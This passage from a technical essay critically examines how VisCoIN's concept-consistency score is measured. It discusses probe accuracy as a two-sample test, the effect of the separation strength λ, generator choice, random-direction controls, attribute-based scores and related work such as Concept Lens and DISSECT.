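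Sampling error matters much less for the dictionary as a whole. The squared spread of VisCoIN's bird scores is 8.4² ≈ 71, and sampling error accounts for roughly 2.5² ≈ 6 of that. Without sampling error, the spread would still be about 8 points, so most of the variation reflects real differences between concepts.

The 200 images aren't independent, however, because they are 100 pairs, each made from one photograph. Both images in a pair share the photograph's pose, background and every concept activation except the one being changed. Suppose the probe has learned that more red means "high", and one bird sits in front of red berries. The berries raise the probe's total s(h) for both images, so it may label both "high" and be right about only one.

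If ρ is the correlation between being right about one drawing of a photograph and being right about the other, and the probe recognises both kinds of drawing equally well, the standard error becomes

√( p(1 − p)(1 + ρ) / 200 )

In the case of the berries, a wrong answer on one drawing comes with a right answer on the other, which makes ρ negative and the standard error smaller. A concept that reverses its effect in some photographs makes ρ positive and the standard error larger. For example, if it usually adds red but removes red from certain birds, the probe will tend to get both drawings of those birds wrong. The simple figure of 2.5 points is a fair approximation, but at an accuracy of 85% the standard error can be anywhere from 2.3 points, if the probe never gets both drawings of a photograph wrong, to 3.6 points, if it always gets both right or both wrong.

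The formula also treats the probe as fixed. Training it on 100 other photographs would give a different boundary and accuracy, and with 512 features and 200 training images the difference could matter. To estimate the full uncertainty, experimenters could repeatedly resample photographs from both sets, keeping each photograph's two drawings together, retrain the probe, and record how much CC_k varies.

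### The classifier two-sample test

Statisticians use almost the same procedure to decide whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016), Lopez-Paz and Oquab label the items in one set 0 and those in the other 1, shuffle all the items together, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are the same, the items give no information about their labels, and the accuracy should stay near 50%. A clearly higher accuracy is evidence that the distributions differ.

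*Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review, traces the idea to a 2004 proposal by Friedman, who compared the scores that a classifier gives to the two sets. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) explains that Friedman's method trained the classifier on all the data and then applied an ordinary one-dimensional test to its scores.

For concept k, the two sets are the high drawings and the zero drawings, and CC_k is the probe's test accuracy. Parekh and colleagues build the training and test sets from different photographs, whereas the standard procedure shuffles all the drawings together before splitting them. Their split is better for paired images, since a random one could put the high drawing of a bird in the training set and its zero drawing in the test set. The probe might then recognise the bird from its background and give the zero drawing the high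 drawing's label.

A two-sample test would easily detect a difference for most of VisCoIN's concepts. An accuracy of 85% on 200 images is about ten standard errors above guessing. But the test only shows that the images generated at high and zero activation differ, which the experimenters already expected because they changed the activation themselves. Consistency depends on how large and how regular the difference is, and even a probe that separates the two sets may not have found the same change in every image.

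The accuracy does set a minimum for the size of the difference. With equal numbers of high and zero drawings, the best accuracy that any classifier can reach is

½ + ½ · TV

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Sampling error aside, an accuracy of 85% therefore means a distance of at least 0.7. The true distance may be larger, because a linear probe on pooled features can miss differences that another classifier would find.

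For the same reason, a low accuracy doesn't show that two sets are alike. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) notes that the standard test may fail to find a difference simply because it has low power, meaning it is poor at detecting differences that exist. In VisCoIN, a concept that moved a headlight without changing its appearance might score near 50% because pooling removes most of the information about position, even though a person would see the change at once.

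Accuracy also discards information, because it counts an image just on the right side of the boundary the same as one far beyond it. With 200 images, it can change only in steps of half a percentage point. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* lists this coarseness as a reason for the low power of accuracy-based tests, along with the need to reserve part of the data for training. Ramdas (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, analyses a simple case in which the two sets have bell-shaped distributions that may differ only in their means. He finds that the power of an accuracy-based test scales with the sample size and the number of dimensions at the best possible rate, but may be lower than the best test's by a small constant factor.

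*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) avoids the loss by using the classifier's estimated probabilities. If a classifier gives an image a probability of 0.9 of being a high drawing, the odds are 9 to 1. If both sets contain the same number of images, these odds estimate how much more likely the image is under one distribution than the other. Combining them over all images approximates the likelihood ratio test, a standard method for choosing between two hypotheses. A support vector machine doesn't produce probabilities, so the experimenters would need to convert its scores or use a probe such as logistic regression.

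*Conformal C2ST* relies on ranking instead. The power of its test depends on how reliably the classifier scores items from one set above items from the other, not on the position of the boundary. Ranking suits the paired drawings particularly well. Experimenters could report the share of test photographs for which the high drawing gets a larger s(h) than the zero drawing. Red berries in the background would affect this share much less, because they raise both totals by a similar amount and leave the order unchanged.

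## Separation strength: how far to turn the concept up

VisCoIN scored 85% for consistency on birds at a separation strength of λ = 2, so the probe compared images generated without the concept to images generated with the concept at twice its highest observed activation. Parekh and colleagues require only that λ be at least 1, and the definition gives no reason to choose 2 over 1.5 or 3.

The consistency test requires turning concepts up, and the experimenter has to choose how far because the concepts have no labels. If annotators have marked which birds have red eyes, the experimenter knows what value "red eye present" should take, but for a learned concept, nobody knows which activation counts as fully present. De Santis and colleagues call this kind of intervention "non-trivial" for unsupervised concepts and avoid it by swapping concept scores at random with a given probability. They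 expect accuracy to fall as that probability rises.

### A fixed direction in the latent space

The translator Ω is linear, so it gives each concept k a fixed direction ω_k in the generator's latent space. If each activation is treated as a single number, the latent vector for an image is the generator's average vector plus one step for each concept:

w = w̄ + Σ_j φ_j(x) · ω_j

This covers only the nine latent vectors that the concepts control. The high and zero drawings of a photograph differ only in concept k, so subtracting one latent vector from the other leaves

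w⁺ − w⁻ = λ · φ_k^max · ω_k

The photograph x doesn't appear on the right-hand side. Every pair of drawings is therefore separated by the same distance in the same direction, and raising λ from 2 to 3 makes that distance half as long again. (Each activation is really a 3 × 3 map, so this holds only if all the positive images receive the same map.)

VisCoIN's concepts are therefore consistent by construction in the latent space. Any inconsistent change the probe detects must arise later, when the generator turns the latent vector into an image or the classifier turns the image into features. The same latent step might enlarge one bird's eye and darken another's wing because the two birds start from different points in the latent space.

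A longer step usually produces a larger visible change. *LARGE* (2021), which edits images by adding a multiple α of a fixed direction to the latent vector, reports that the size of the effect is often proportional to α. It uses this proportionality to measure a property of an image from its position along the direction. If VisCoIN's concepts behave similarly, the change at λ = 3 should be about 1.5 times the change at λ = 2.

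### One symbol with two meanings

Parekh and colleagues use λ both in the consistency test, where it multiplies the highest activation in the pool of 100 photographs, and in making the pictures from which people name concepts, where it multiplies the image's own activation. If a photograph activates a concept at 40% of the pool's maximum, λ = 2 raises the activation to 80% of the maximum in a picture, which is still within the observed range. In the consistency test, λ = 2 raises it to 200% of the maximum, five times the photograph's own activation, and λ = 3 raises it to 7.5 times.

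The starting points also differ: a person compares the enhanced picture with the reconstruction, whereas the probe compares it with the zero drawing. The published pictures multiply the activation by 4, so for the photograph that activates the concept most, the person sees a change of three times the maximum activation. For the photograph at 40% of the maximum, the person sees a change of only 1.2 times the maximum. For the probe at λ = 2, the change is twice the maximum in both cases. A high consistency score therefore doesn't show that a person would notice the change in a photograph where the concept is only moderately active.

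Using the maximum also makes the test depend on a single photograph. If one image activates the concept at 10 and the other 99 stay below 4, then λ = 2 sets the activation to 20 everywhere, which is more than five times its natural level in the other 99 images. A high percentile, such as the 95th, would be a steadier reference.

### From 2 to 3

Parekh and colleagues repeated the consistency test at λ = 3. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across concepts, in per cent.

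| Data set | System | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | Rise in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | VisCoIN | 85.5 ± 13.9 | 90.9 ± 13.8 | 5.4 |
| | FLINT | 82.6 ± 22.7 | 83.4 ± 22.9 | 0.8 |
| | FLAEM | 57 ± 17.3 | 59.5 ± 19.2 | 2.5 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | VisCoIN | 85 ± 8.4 | 93.4 ± 6.2 | 8.4 |
| | FLINT | 72.6 ± 18 | 76.4 ± 20.8 | 3.8 |
| | FLAEM | 55.6 ± 13.6 | 56.7 ± 14.1 | 1.1 |
| Stanford Cars | VisCoIN | 82.7 ± 8.3 | 91.6 ± 6.3 | 8.9 |
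| | FLINT | 70 ± 16.3 | 77.3 ± 19.6 | 7.3 |
| | FLAEM | 54.9 ± 13.3 | 55.2 ± 13.5 | 0.3 |

All nine means rise, and the order of the systems stays the same. On faces, however, VisCoIN's lead over FLINT grows from within one standard error at λ = 2 to 7.5 points, or about 2.2 standard errors, at λ = 3. The choice of λ could therefore determine whether a reader considers the two systems equal or prefers VisCoIN.

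Parekh and colleagues conclude that emphasising a concept makes the visual changes "stronger and consistent", and note that VisCoIN tends to gain more than the other systems. Increasing λ is certain to make the changes stronger. It is harder to tell whether they also become more alike from image to image, because a larger change of exactly the same kind would also be easier for a probe to detect.

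### How much of the rise follows from λ alone

A simple model can estimate how much accuracy should rise if the only effect of λ is to make the changes larger. This rough calculation is not a published result, and only the input accuracies come from Parekh and colleagues.

Suppose the probe gives each image a score, and the scores of the zero drawings follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ. The scores of the high drawings follow a curve of the same shape, shifted upwards by aλ, where a is the shift for each unit of λ. The best boundary lies halfway between the two curves. An image lands on the wrong side if its score strays more than aλ/2 from its own average towards the other curve. The accuracy is therefore

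accuracy = N(λa / 2σ)

where N(z) is the normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. N(0) is 50%, N(1) is 84% and N(2) is 98%.

For VisCoIN on birds, the accuracy at λ = 2 is 85%. Since N(1.036) = 0.85, λa/2σ must be 1.036. At λ = 3 it is 1.5 times as large, or 1.555, which gives a predicted accuracy of N(1.555) = 94%, compared with the published 93.4%. The model thus predicts a rise of 9 points, while Parekh and colleagues found 8.4, and it does so without assuming that the changes became any more alike.

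The same calculation for faces starts from 85.5% and predicts 94.4%, but the published figure is 90.9%. FLINT's face concepts should reach 92% and reach only 83.4%. In fact, all nine published means fall short of the prediction, if only slightly in some rows. (FLAEM's predictions are 60.4%, 58.4% and 57.3% for faces, birds and cars.)

The shortfall arises because the calculation treats a whole dictionary as one average concept. According to the model, a concept that scores 50% has no effect and gains nothing from a higher λ. A concept that scores 79% gains the most, 9.7 points, and one that scores 99% can gain only about 1 point. Two concepts that score 71% and 99% average 85%, but at λ = 3 they should score 79.7% and almost 100%. Their average would then be 89.8%, rather than the 94% predicted for a single concept that scores 85%. As long as no concept scores below 50%, differences among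 concepts can only lower the predicted average.

The published spread can be used to account roughly for such differences. Suppose half the concepts score one standard deviation above the mean at λ = 2 and half score one below. For VisCoIN's birds, the groups would score 93.4% and 76.6%. Applying the model to each group gives a new mean and spread. FLINT's face scores are too skewed for equal groups, but the published mean and spread can be reproduced if 63% of the concepts score 100% and 37% score 53%.

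| Data set | System | Predicted, all concepts equal | Predicted, two groups | Published at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | VisCoIN | 94.4 | 90.2 ± 9.8 | 90.9 ± 13.8 |
| | FLINT | 92.0 | 83.1 ± 22.0 | 83.4 ± 22.9 |
| Birds | VisCoIN | 94.0 | 92.5 ± 6.3 | 93.4 ± 6.2 |
| | FLINT | 81.6 | 77.2 ± 20.4 | 76.4 ± 20.8 |
| Cars | VisCoIN | 92.1 | 90.8 ± 7.0 | 91.6 ± 6.3 |
| | FLINT | 78.4 | 75.2 ± 19.7 | 77.3 ± 19.6 |

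With two groups, the predicted mean is within 1 point of the published mean in five of the six rows. The model also explains why the spread shrinks for VisCoIN on birds and cars but grows for FLINT. Most of VisCoIN's concepts on these data sets already have a clear effect, so a higher λ moves them all towards 100%. FLINT seems to have many concepts with little or no effect, which stay near 50% while the others improve.

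The prediction clearly fails only for the spread of VisCoIN's face scores, which stayed at 13.8 instead of falling to 9.8. It may be that most of the face concepts do well and a few do nothing at any strength, which two equal groups can't represent.

The model leaves out FLAEM's two-group prediction because the lower group would score about 42% on birds, well below chance, which makes little sense for a probe. FLAEM's small rises suggest that most of its concepts have no effect the probe can detect. If so, no value of λ would help.

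The larger changes alone can explain nearly all of the rise from λ = 2 to λ = 3. VisCoIN's larger gains aren't additional evidence in its favour, because its concepts score in the range where increasing λ has the most effect. This explanation assumes that σ doesn't grow with λ, and two values of λ aren't enough to show whether that holds over a wider range.

The model also gives an estimate of the consistency score without exaggeration. At λ = 1, where the positive images have the highest activation found in the pool, it predicts an accuracy of about 70% for VisCoIN on birds. This is only an extrapolation, because Parekh and colleagues publish no result at λ = 1. If it is right, more than 40% of the headline score's margin above guessing comes from turning concepts up beyond the highest activation in the pool.

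### How far a latent edit stays realistic

With any λ above 1, the generator must produce an image outside the range of the photographs in the pool. A linear translator just takes a longer step, but the generator was trained to produce images from a certain kind of latent vector, and its images become less reliable as the vectors move away from that kind.

In image editing, *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) solves a two-class problem to find a boundary in the latent space for a facial attribute, then edits faces by moving their latent vectors across it. This works well near the boundary, where the face changes gradually, but moving too far from it severely changes the face's appearance. *Diamond in the rough* (2021) makes generated images more realistic by moving their latent vectors towards averages that represent well-drawn samples. VisCoIN's training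 similarly favours vectors near the average, and Parekh and colleagues show that, for birds, the average vector produces an image typical of the data set.

There is no general rule for how far to turn up a concept. *Trained Latent Space Navigation to Prevent Lack of Photorealism in Generated Images* (2023) notes that the distance a latent vector can move in one update without losing photorealism "remains unknown". For VisCoIN, Parekh and colleagues judged their images by eye and found factors up to 3 or 4 reliable.

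That range seems to cover the consistency test too. The published pictures start from the photographs that activate a concept most, so a factor of 4 means an activation close to four times the maximum. The test goes no higher than three times the maximum. Fivefold and larger increases in weakly activated photographs matter less than they appear to, because the latent vector's distance from the average depends on the activation itself, not on the factor by which it grew. But someone judging a few selected pictures may miss faults that a probe trained on 200 images would find.

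FID gives some numerical support. VisCoIN's good scores on birds and cars come from images generated at a factor of 4, the largest that Parekh and colleagues use, and on faces it scores 9.83 against FLINT's 21.12. However, FID may not reflect a minority of badly generated images, and nobody has published separate scores for the high and zero images in the consistency test.

Two features of VisCoIN's design could make long steps riskier. First, it places images in an extended latent space, W+, which has a separate vector for each level of detail, while StyleGAN was trained on a smaller space, W, with one vector for all levels. According to *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022), W+ allows closer reconstructions but W gives better results when editing. VisCoIN needs good reconstructions, but using W+ to get them makes the edits that the consistency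 test relies on worse. Second, its single linear layer always follows a straight line through the latent space, which Parekh and colleagues acknowledge isn't necessarily the best path.

Poor realism could even raise the consistency score. Unlike the zero drawings, the high drawings lie beyond the range of ordinary activations, so any artefacts will appear mainly in them. If the artefacts are always of the same kind, such as a smeared texture, the probe can learn to recognise them and score well without detecting the concept.

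This is plausible because image quality has a direction in the latent space. The face-editing study repaired badly drawn faces by moving their latent vectors along such a direction. *Trained Latent Space Navigation* describes earlier work that used 4,000 hand-labelled bad images to train a linear support vector machine, the same type of classifier as VisCoIN's probe. That work then moved collapsed images towards the good side of the classifier's boundary. If a concept's direction ω_k points even partly towards poor quality, a large λ will degrade every image in the same way. To check for this, an experimenter could train one probe on many concepts at once and test whether it separates high drawings from zero drawings of a concept left out of its training. If it does, it is probably detecting a general sign of exaggeration.

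### The same λ with another generator

A factor of 2 also has different effects in different systems. The length of the latent step depends on the highest activation and the length of ω_k, both of which the system learns, and the visible change depends on how strongly the generator responds to that step. Parekh and colleagues' experiment with ProgressiveGAN on faces, which replaced only the generator, shows how much the choice of generator matters.

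| Measure | StyleGAN2-ADA | ProgressiveGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency at λ = 2 (%) | 85.5 ± 13.9 | 93.8 ± 6.8 |
| Median faithfulness at τ = 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy of g (%) | 87.71 | 87.82 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.405 | 0.453 |
| Pixel error (lower is better) | 0.094 | 0.095 |
| FID (lower is better) | 8.55 | 6.98 |

ProgressiveGAN scores higher than StyleGAN2-ADA on both consistency and faithfulness, although its LPIPS is worse. If the cause is stronger changes in the image, as Parekh and colleagues suspect, a larger λ should also raise StyleGAN2-ADA's consistency. Under the equal-concepts model, StyleGAN2-ADA would need a λ of about 2.9 to match ProgressiveGAN's 93.8% at λ = 2. It actually needs a larger λ than that, since it reaches only 90.9% at λ = 3.

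The faithfulness scores suggest that exaggerated activations aren't the only cause. The faithfulness test has no λ and only lowers activations from their natural level to zero, yet the median fall more than doubles. Part of the increase may come from the absence of Φ′ in the ProgressiveGAN version, but a generator that responds more strongly to each concept would raise both scores.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that ProgressiveGAN leads to better concepts. ProgressiveGAN may just produce a larger change for the same λ. Comparisons between VisCoIN and FLINT have the same weakness, because FLINT's decoder was trained to match pixels and takes the activations directly, without a translator or a pretrained latent space. Using the same λ for both systems doesn't ensure that the visible changes are equally large.

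An experimenter could instead match the size of the changes by adjusting λ for each system until the average LPIPS distance between each high drawing and its zero drawing is the same across systems. If VisCoIN still scored higher than FLINT, the size of the changes, at least as LPIPS measures it, could not explain the difference. λ would need a limit, since a system whose concepts barely affect the image might require a value far outside the reliable range.

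### A curve instead of one value

Reporting consistency at several strengths would be more informative than choosing one. The most important strength to add is λ = 1, because some photograph in the pool really has that activation. Scores at 1, 2, 3 and 4 would show whether a concept has a clear effect at natural strength, has one only when exaggerated, or never has an effect the probe can recognise. This takes little extra work, because only the small linear probe has to be retrained and the zero drawings can be reused.

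A curve can be summarised by the smallest λ at which a concept reaches a set accuracy, such as 90%. In the model this is

λ₉₀ = 2 × 1.28 × σ / a

because N(1.28) is 90%. If the average score on birds at λ = 2 is treated as that of a single concept, λ₉₀ is about 2.5 for VisCoIN, 4.3 for FLINT and 18 for FLAEM. This summary avoids the ceiling at 100%, where strong concepts become impossible to tell apart. It also shows when a target is out of reach, because a λ of 18 has no practical meaning if the generator is reliable only up to 3 or 4.

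For real dictionaries, experimenters should find λ₉₀ for each concept separately and record "not reached by 4" where that applies. They could then report the share of concepts that reach 90% at each strength, which would reveal concepts that have no effect, whereas a mean would hide them. With 200 test images, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, or about 0.2 in λ₉₀ for a typical VisCoIN bird concept.

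A further check would test whether the probe trained on exaggerated images also works on natural ones. The experimenter trains the probe at λ = 3 and tests it on drawings made at λ = 1 and λ = 0. Accuracy will be lower than at λ = 3, partly because the boundary is now too far towards the high side. A fairer measure is how often the probe scores a photograph's λ = 1 drawing higher than its λ = 0 drawing. If it nearly always does, the exaggerated and natural changes have the same direction in the classifier's features, but if it does so only about half the time, the probe has learned something that appears only when the concept is turned up too far.

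## What probe accuracy does and does not prove

A good probe score means that the high and zero drawings differ in a way that carries over to new photographs. Parekh and colleagues also want to conclude from it that a person who turns the concept up will see similar changes in different images. This assumes that the probe relies on the same differences that the person notices, and that a boundary that works for all the photographs reflects the same change in each. Either assumption can fail, sometimes without lowering the score.

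### Faint changes everywhere, large changes in one place

The probe receives one number for each of 512 feature maps, and each map has 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions. If pooling takes the average, a tiny change at every position can shift that number more than a large change at a few positions.

Suppose the values at single positions vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 1,024 such values has a standard deviation of 1/32, or about 0.03. Suppose also that at high activation the generator leaves a faint grain over the whole image, which adds 0.1 to the value at every position. A person would probably miss the grain, but it raises the average by 0.1, which is 3.2 times the average's standard deviation. The bell-curve model of the probe's scores, applied earlier to the separation strength, then gives an accuracy of N(1.6), or about 95%.

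A red eye has the opposite problem. Each position covers 8 × 8 pixels of the drawing, so an eye might fill only four positions. If the concept adds 5 at each of them, a person will see the change at once, but the average over all 1,024 positions rises by only 20/1,024, or 0.02. That is about 0.6 of the average's standard deviation, so the probe's accuracy is N(0.31), or 62%.

These invented figures exaggerate the contrast, because neighbouring positions have similar values, so averaging reduces noise less, and the probe can combine small signals from many maps. Max pooling would also preserve a strong local change much better. But the example shows why a probe can rate an invisible artefact above the change the concept is named after.

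A picture of the difference between two drawings would help tell these cases apart. Parekh and colleagues subtract the reconstruction from the drawing made with the activation multiplied by 4, to show viewers where the image changed. They warn that simple subtraction can hide a change such as darker feathers, and suggest reversing the subtraction or plotting the size of the change at each pixel. An experimenter could use such a plot to cover the eye in both drawings and run the probe again. If the probe's accuracy for a "red eye" concept hardly falls, it was relying on something else.

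### Two changes in one concept

Some of VisCoIN's face concepts change two features at once, such as a squint and a beard or a smile and long hair. Such combinations don't lower the consistency score and may even raise it.

Let d be the distance between the average probe scores of the high and zero drawings, in standard deviations, so that the accuracy is N(d/2). If a concept makes two changes that the probe can detect independently, with separations d₁ and d₂, the best linear probe combines them:

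d = √(d₁² + d₂²)

With d₁ = d₂ = 2, either change alone would give 84% accuracy, and the two together give 92%. Splitting the concept into separate "squint" and "beard" concepts would make the dictionary easier to understand but lower its mean consistency.

A concept that always adds both a squint and a beard is perfectly consistent, and CC_k is not meant to test whether a concept makes only one change. But the probe can score well even if only one of the changes is reliable. If the concept adds a squint to every face and a beard to only half of them, the probe can detect it from the squint alone. Someone who has named the concept "beard" will then be wrong about half the faces, despite the high CC_k.

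### Different changes in different species

A flat boundary can't separate the drawings if a concept makes opposite changes in different images, but it may well separate them if the changes differ without being opposite.

Imagine that a concept enlarges the eye of one species, darkens the wings of a second, lengthens the beak of a third and adds stripes to a fourth. In a space of 512 dimensions, these changes can easily point in four directions at right angles to each other. A probe can then add up the evidence for all four and label a drawing "high" if the total is large enough. If m species each show their own change with separation d, and the differences between the species themselves don't interfere, the accuracy is

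N( d / (2√m) )

For d = 4, a concept that makes the same change in every species scores 98%, while one that makes four unrelated changes in four species still scores 84%, about the same as VisCoIN's mean of 85% on birds. Nothing suggests that VisCoIN's concepts make unrelated changes in different species, but the score alone can't rule it out.

The training and test photographs both come from the concept's most relevant classes, so the probe can learn each species' change separately. A better split would train the probe on some species and test it on another. If the concept makes the same change in every species, accuracy should stay about the same. In the example with four unrelated changes, it would drop to about 50%, because the probe was not trained on the change in the fourth species.

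The same 200 drawings also allow a more direct measure. Let Δ(x) be the difference between the features of a photograph's high and zero drawings:

Δ(x) = h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)

The average cosine between Δ(x) and Δ(x′) over all pairs of photographs is 1 if every change points in the same direction and about 0 if the directions are unrelated. With 25 photographs from each of the four species, the average would be about 0.24, because only about a quarter of the pairs come from the same species. Subtracting one drawing from the other also removes most of the background's influence.

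### The missing random direction

VisCoIN's translator is linear, so turning a concept up moves every photograph's latent vector by the same step. Perhaps any step of that size would produce a change a probe can recognise. Parekh and colleagues compare the relevant concepts with randomly chosen ones when measuring faithfulness, but they report no random baseline for consistency.

How much this matters depends on the generator. Let J(w) be the matrix that describes how the probe's features respond to a small movement away from the latent vector w. For a step s,

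h(w + s) − h(w) ≈ J(w) · s

If J(w) is nearly the same for all photographs, then every step changes their features in nearly the same way. A random direction will score well if its effect is large enough, and the score mainly describes the generator. If J(w) varies a great deal, only special directions have a regular effect, and a high score shows that training has found one. (The formula is only a rough guide here, because the steps in the consistency test are large.)

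Researchers who probe language models use a similar check. Suppose a probe identifies each word's part of speech from a network's internal features. The features may encode grammar, or the probe may have memorised which words are nouns. To find out, researchers also train the probe on a control task, in which each word has a fixed random label. The probe can succeed at this only by memorising, so they subtract its accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one.

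Random labels would be too easy a control for VisCoIN, because a probe that memorised them would still score only about 50% on new photographs. A useful control keeps the labels but replaces the concept with a random direction in the part of the latent space that the concepts control. The experimenter scales this direction to the length of the concept's step, adds it to the latent vectors of the zero drawings, and trains a new probe. The experimenter repeats this with many random directions and reports the gap between their accuracy and the concept's.

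Even at equal length, the control may be too weak, because many latent directions could have almost no visible effect. A fairer control would have its length adjusted until the images change by the same amount on average. *Concept Lens* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2024), a tool for exploring edits to generated images, offers a more demanding control. It takes its edit directions from the generator's weights and leaves out the strongest one because it tends to change the image greatly without any meaningful content. If a probe recognised that direction as easily as "red eye", the probe's accuracy would be poor evidence that a concept means anything.

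Blends of concepts would provide another control. Half a step of "red eye" plus half a step of "blue upperparts" is also a fixed direction, and a probe may detect it just as well. If blends score as high as the original concepts, consistency is no reason to prefer the learned concepts to arbitrary mixtures of them.

One defence of the score is that a fixed direction isn't enough to get a high score. The decoders of FLINT and FLAEM also begin with a linear operation on the activations, yet FLAEM's concepts score only about 55% on birds. But those decoders are much weaker than StyleGAN2-ADA, so this doesn't show how random directions would do in VisCoIN.

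The better reply is that the user doesn't need the concept to beat a random direction. Someone who looks at a few redrawn cowbirds wants to know whether other birds will change in the same way, and a consistent change is useful even if it comes entirely from the generator. This is a sound defence of VisCoIN's pictures, but it doesn't justify attributing the 85% to the concepts or treating VisCoIN's lead over FLINT as evidence of a better dictionary.

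### Counting named attributes

Parekh and colleagues also tried a version of consistency based on human-labelled attributes. Annotators marked 312 attributes in the bird photographs, such as the colour or pattern of a body part. Generated images have no such labels, so the researchers trained a separate ResNet50 to predict the probability of each attribute.

For a concept k, they take the set X_k of all test images from classes where its average relevance exceeds 0.5. They draw each image with the concept at zero and at three times its highest activation, and run the attribute predictor on both drawings. An attribute counts as changed if its probability rises by more than the part-change threshold, written here as t. The score is the share of images in which attribute j changes, for whichever attribute gives the largest share:

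CC_k^part = max over j of [ share of x in X_k with p_j(x⁺) − p_j(x⁻) > t ]

For example, if "red eye" changes in 62 of 100 images, "red belly" in 40, and every other attribute in fewer, the score is 62%. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across concepts as percentages.

| Part-change threshold | VisCoIN | FLINT | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 77.7 ± 13.2 | 56.6 ± 27.5 | 21.1 |
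| 0.1 | 64.4 ± 16.1 | 39.6 ± 27.1 | 24.8 |
| 0.2 | 41.7 ± 15.7 | 18.8 ± 20.8 | 22.9 |

VisCoIN leads by more than 20 points at every threshold, but the scores themselves depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, even at three times the highest activation, an average VisCoIN concept changes no single attribute in more than 42% of the relevant images. The probe's accuracy at the same strength is 93.4%.

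Many of the changes are also small. For the attribute that gives a concept its score at the 0.05 threshold, the share of images at 0.2 can't be larger than the concept's score at 0.2. So on average, that attribute's probability rises by between 0.05 and 0.2 in at least 36% of the images. A rise from 0.30 to 0.38 would count at the lowest threshold, but few people comparing the two drawings would say the bird had acquired a new attribute.

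This version handles some of the difficult cases better than the probe. A concept that makes four unrelated changes in four species would raise any one attribute in only about a quarter of the images. The predictor was trained on photographs to recognise named features, so a faint grain is less likely to produce a high score, though it might still disturb the predictions. But because the score is a maximum, a concept that raises both "red eye" and "striped wing" is scored only on whichever changes more often. Reporting how many attributes change in at least half of the images would reveal such combinations.

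The score can also miss real changes. It counts only increases, so a concept that only removes a crest scores zero. And if the zero drawing already has an attribute probability of 0.85, that probability can't rise by 0.2.

### The bias from choosing the best of 312

Taking the maximum over 312 attributes inflates the score, because some attribute will do well by luck. Suppose that a concept has no real effect, but that random variation in the drawings pushes each attribute over the threshold in a share p of the images. If the attributes vary independently, the largest of the 312 shares, over n images, will be around

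p + 2.9 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

The 2.9 is roughly how far the largest of 312 draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations.

The published sparsity figures allow a rough estimate of n. In VisCoIN, each bird class has on average 6.1 concepts with a class-average relevance above 0.5. That makes 1,220 class-concept pairs across all classes, or an average of 4.8 classes for each of the 256 concepts. With up to 30 test images per class, this gives about 140 images per concept. The same calculation for FLINT gives 2.7 classes and about 80 images per concept.

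If p is 20%, the best attribute would reach about 30% with 140 images, 33% with 80, and 41% for a concept that is relevant to only one species. Nobody has measured p, and it is probably lower than 20% at the highest threshold. Many attributes are also correlated, which reduces the number of independent chances. Even so, a score of 41.7% may be partly luck.

Chance doesn't explain VisCoIN's lead, however, because FLINT's concepts have fewer relevant images, so taking the maximum should favour FLINT. The decoders are more likely to make the comparison unfair, since a predictor trained on photographs may respond weakly to the poor images FLINT's decoder produces, regardless of what FLINT's concepts encode.

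Experimenters could easily remove the selection bias by choosing the best attribute on the training images and measuring its share on the test images, just as the probe is trained and tested on separate sets. Publishing which attribute was chosen for each concept would also help. If the same one was chosen for dozens of unrelated concepts, it would probably be responding to exaggerated images in general.

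### The size of an edit and how much it varies

A probe's accuracy mixes the strength of a change with its regularity, and Jeong and colleagues measure the two separately. In most of their experiments, they sample 400 latent vectors and 400 edit directions for a StyleGAN2 generator, and apply every direction to every image. They compute how far each edit moves the image in the feature space of another network:

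distance = ‖F(G(w)) − F(G(w + αd))‖

Here d is the edit direction, α its strength and F the network that computes the features. For one direction, the mean distance over a group of images measures the size of the edit, and the standard deviation measures how much it varies across those images. A large mean with a small standard deviation suggests a strong and consistent edit.

In one example from Jeong and colleagues, a direction closes the eyes of most cats but not those of a group of kittens. They found that kittens in the data usually have their eyes open, so the generator may have had little chance to learn the change. In another group, the same direction also opens the cats' mouths. A single score for the direction would average over these groups, whereas the tool lets a user find and inspect them.

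They also found that several small clusters of directions removed glasses from faces. When they reclustered the directions using only pictures of women with glasses, one cluster removed the glasses and changed little else. An edit can therefore look more consistent on a narrower set of images, and VisCoIN's consistency test also uses a narrow set.

Distances are also limited because they ignore direction. If a concept enlarges one bird's eye and darkens another's wing by the same distance, the variability is zero. Jeong and colleagues describe their measure as a proxy for consistent meaning and rely on users to look at the images, but they had not yet evaluated the tool with users.

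### Whether the concepts differ from each other

A dictionary could score 100% for consistency even if all its concepts had the same effect. Each probe only distinguishes the presence of one concept from its absence, so 256 copies of "red eye" would all pass.

In *DISSECT*, Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021) test for this with a measure they call distinctness. Their system learns several concepts, each a way to edit an image so that a classifier changes its answer. To score the concepts, they train a second classifier to identify from the original and edited images which concept was used.

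One DISSECT experiment used a smile detector that was deliberately biased by training it on smiling faces with blond hair or a fringe and on other faces with neither. DISSECT found both biases, with one concept that mainly turned hair blond and another that added a fringe. The strongest alternative, an earlier method modified to learn two concepts, made the same change with both. The accuracy of the second classifier was 95.0% for DISSECT and 18.7% for the alternative.

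An accuracy far below 50% is strange with only two concepts to choose from. The second classifier could apparently decline to name either one, since for the alternative method it found only 15.2% of the correct answers, and half of the answers it gave were wrong. On synthetic pictures of skin lesions, accuracy was instead misleadingly high, and a different method reached 85.1% without a single correct identification. Precision and recall are therefore more reliable than accuracy here. On those pictures, DISSECT had 96.5% precision and 74.6% recall.

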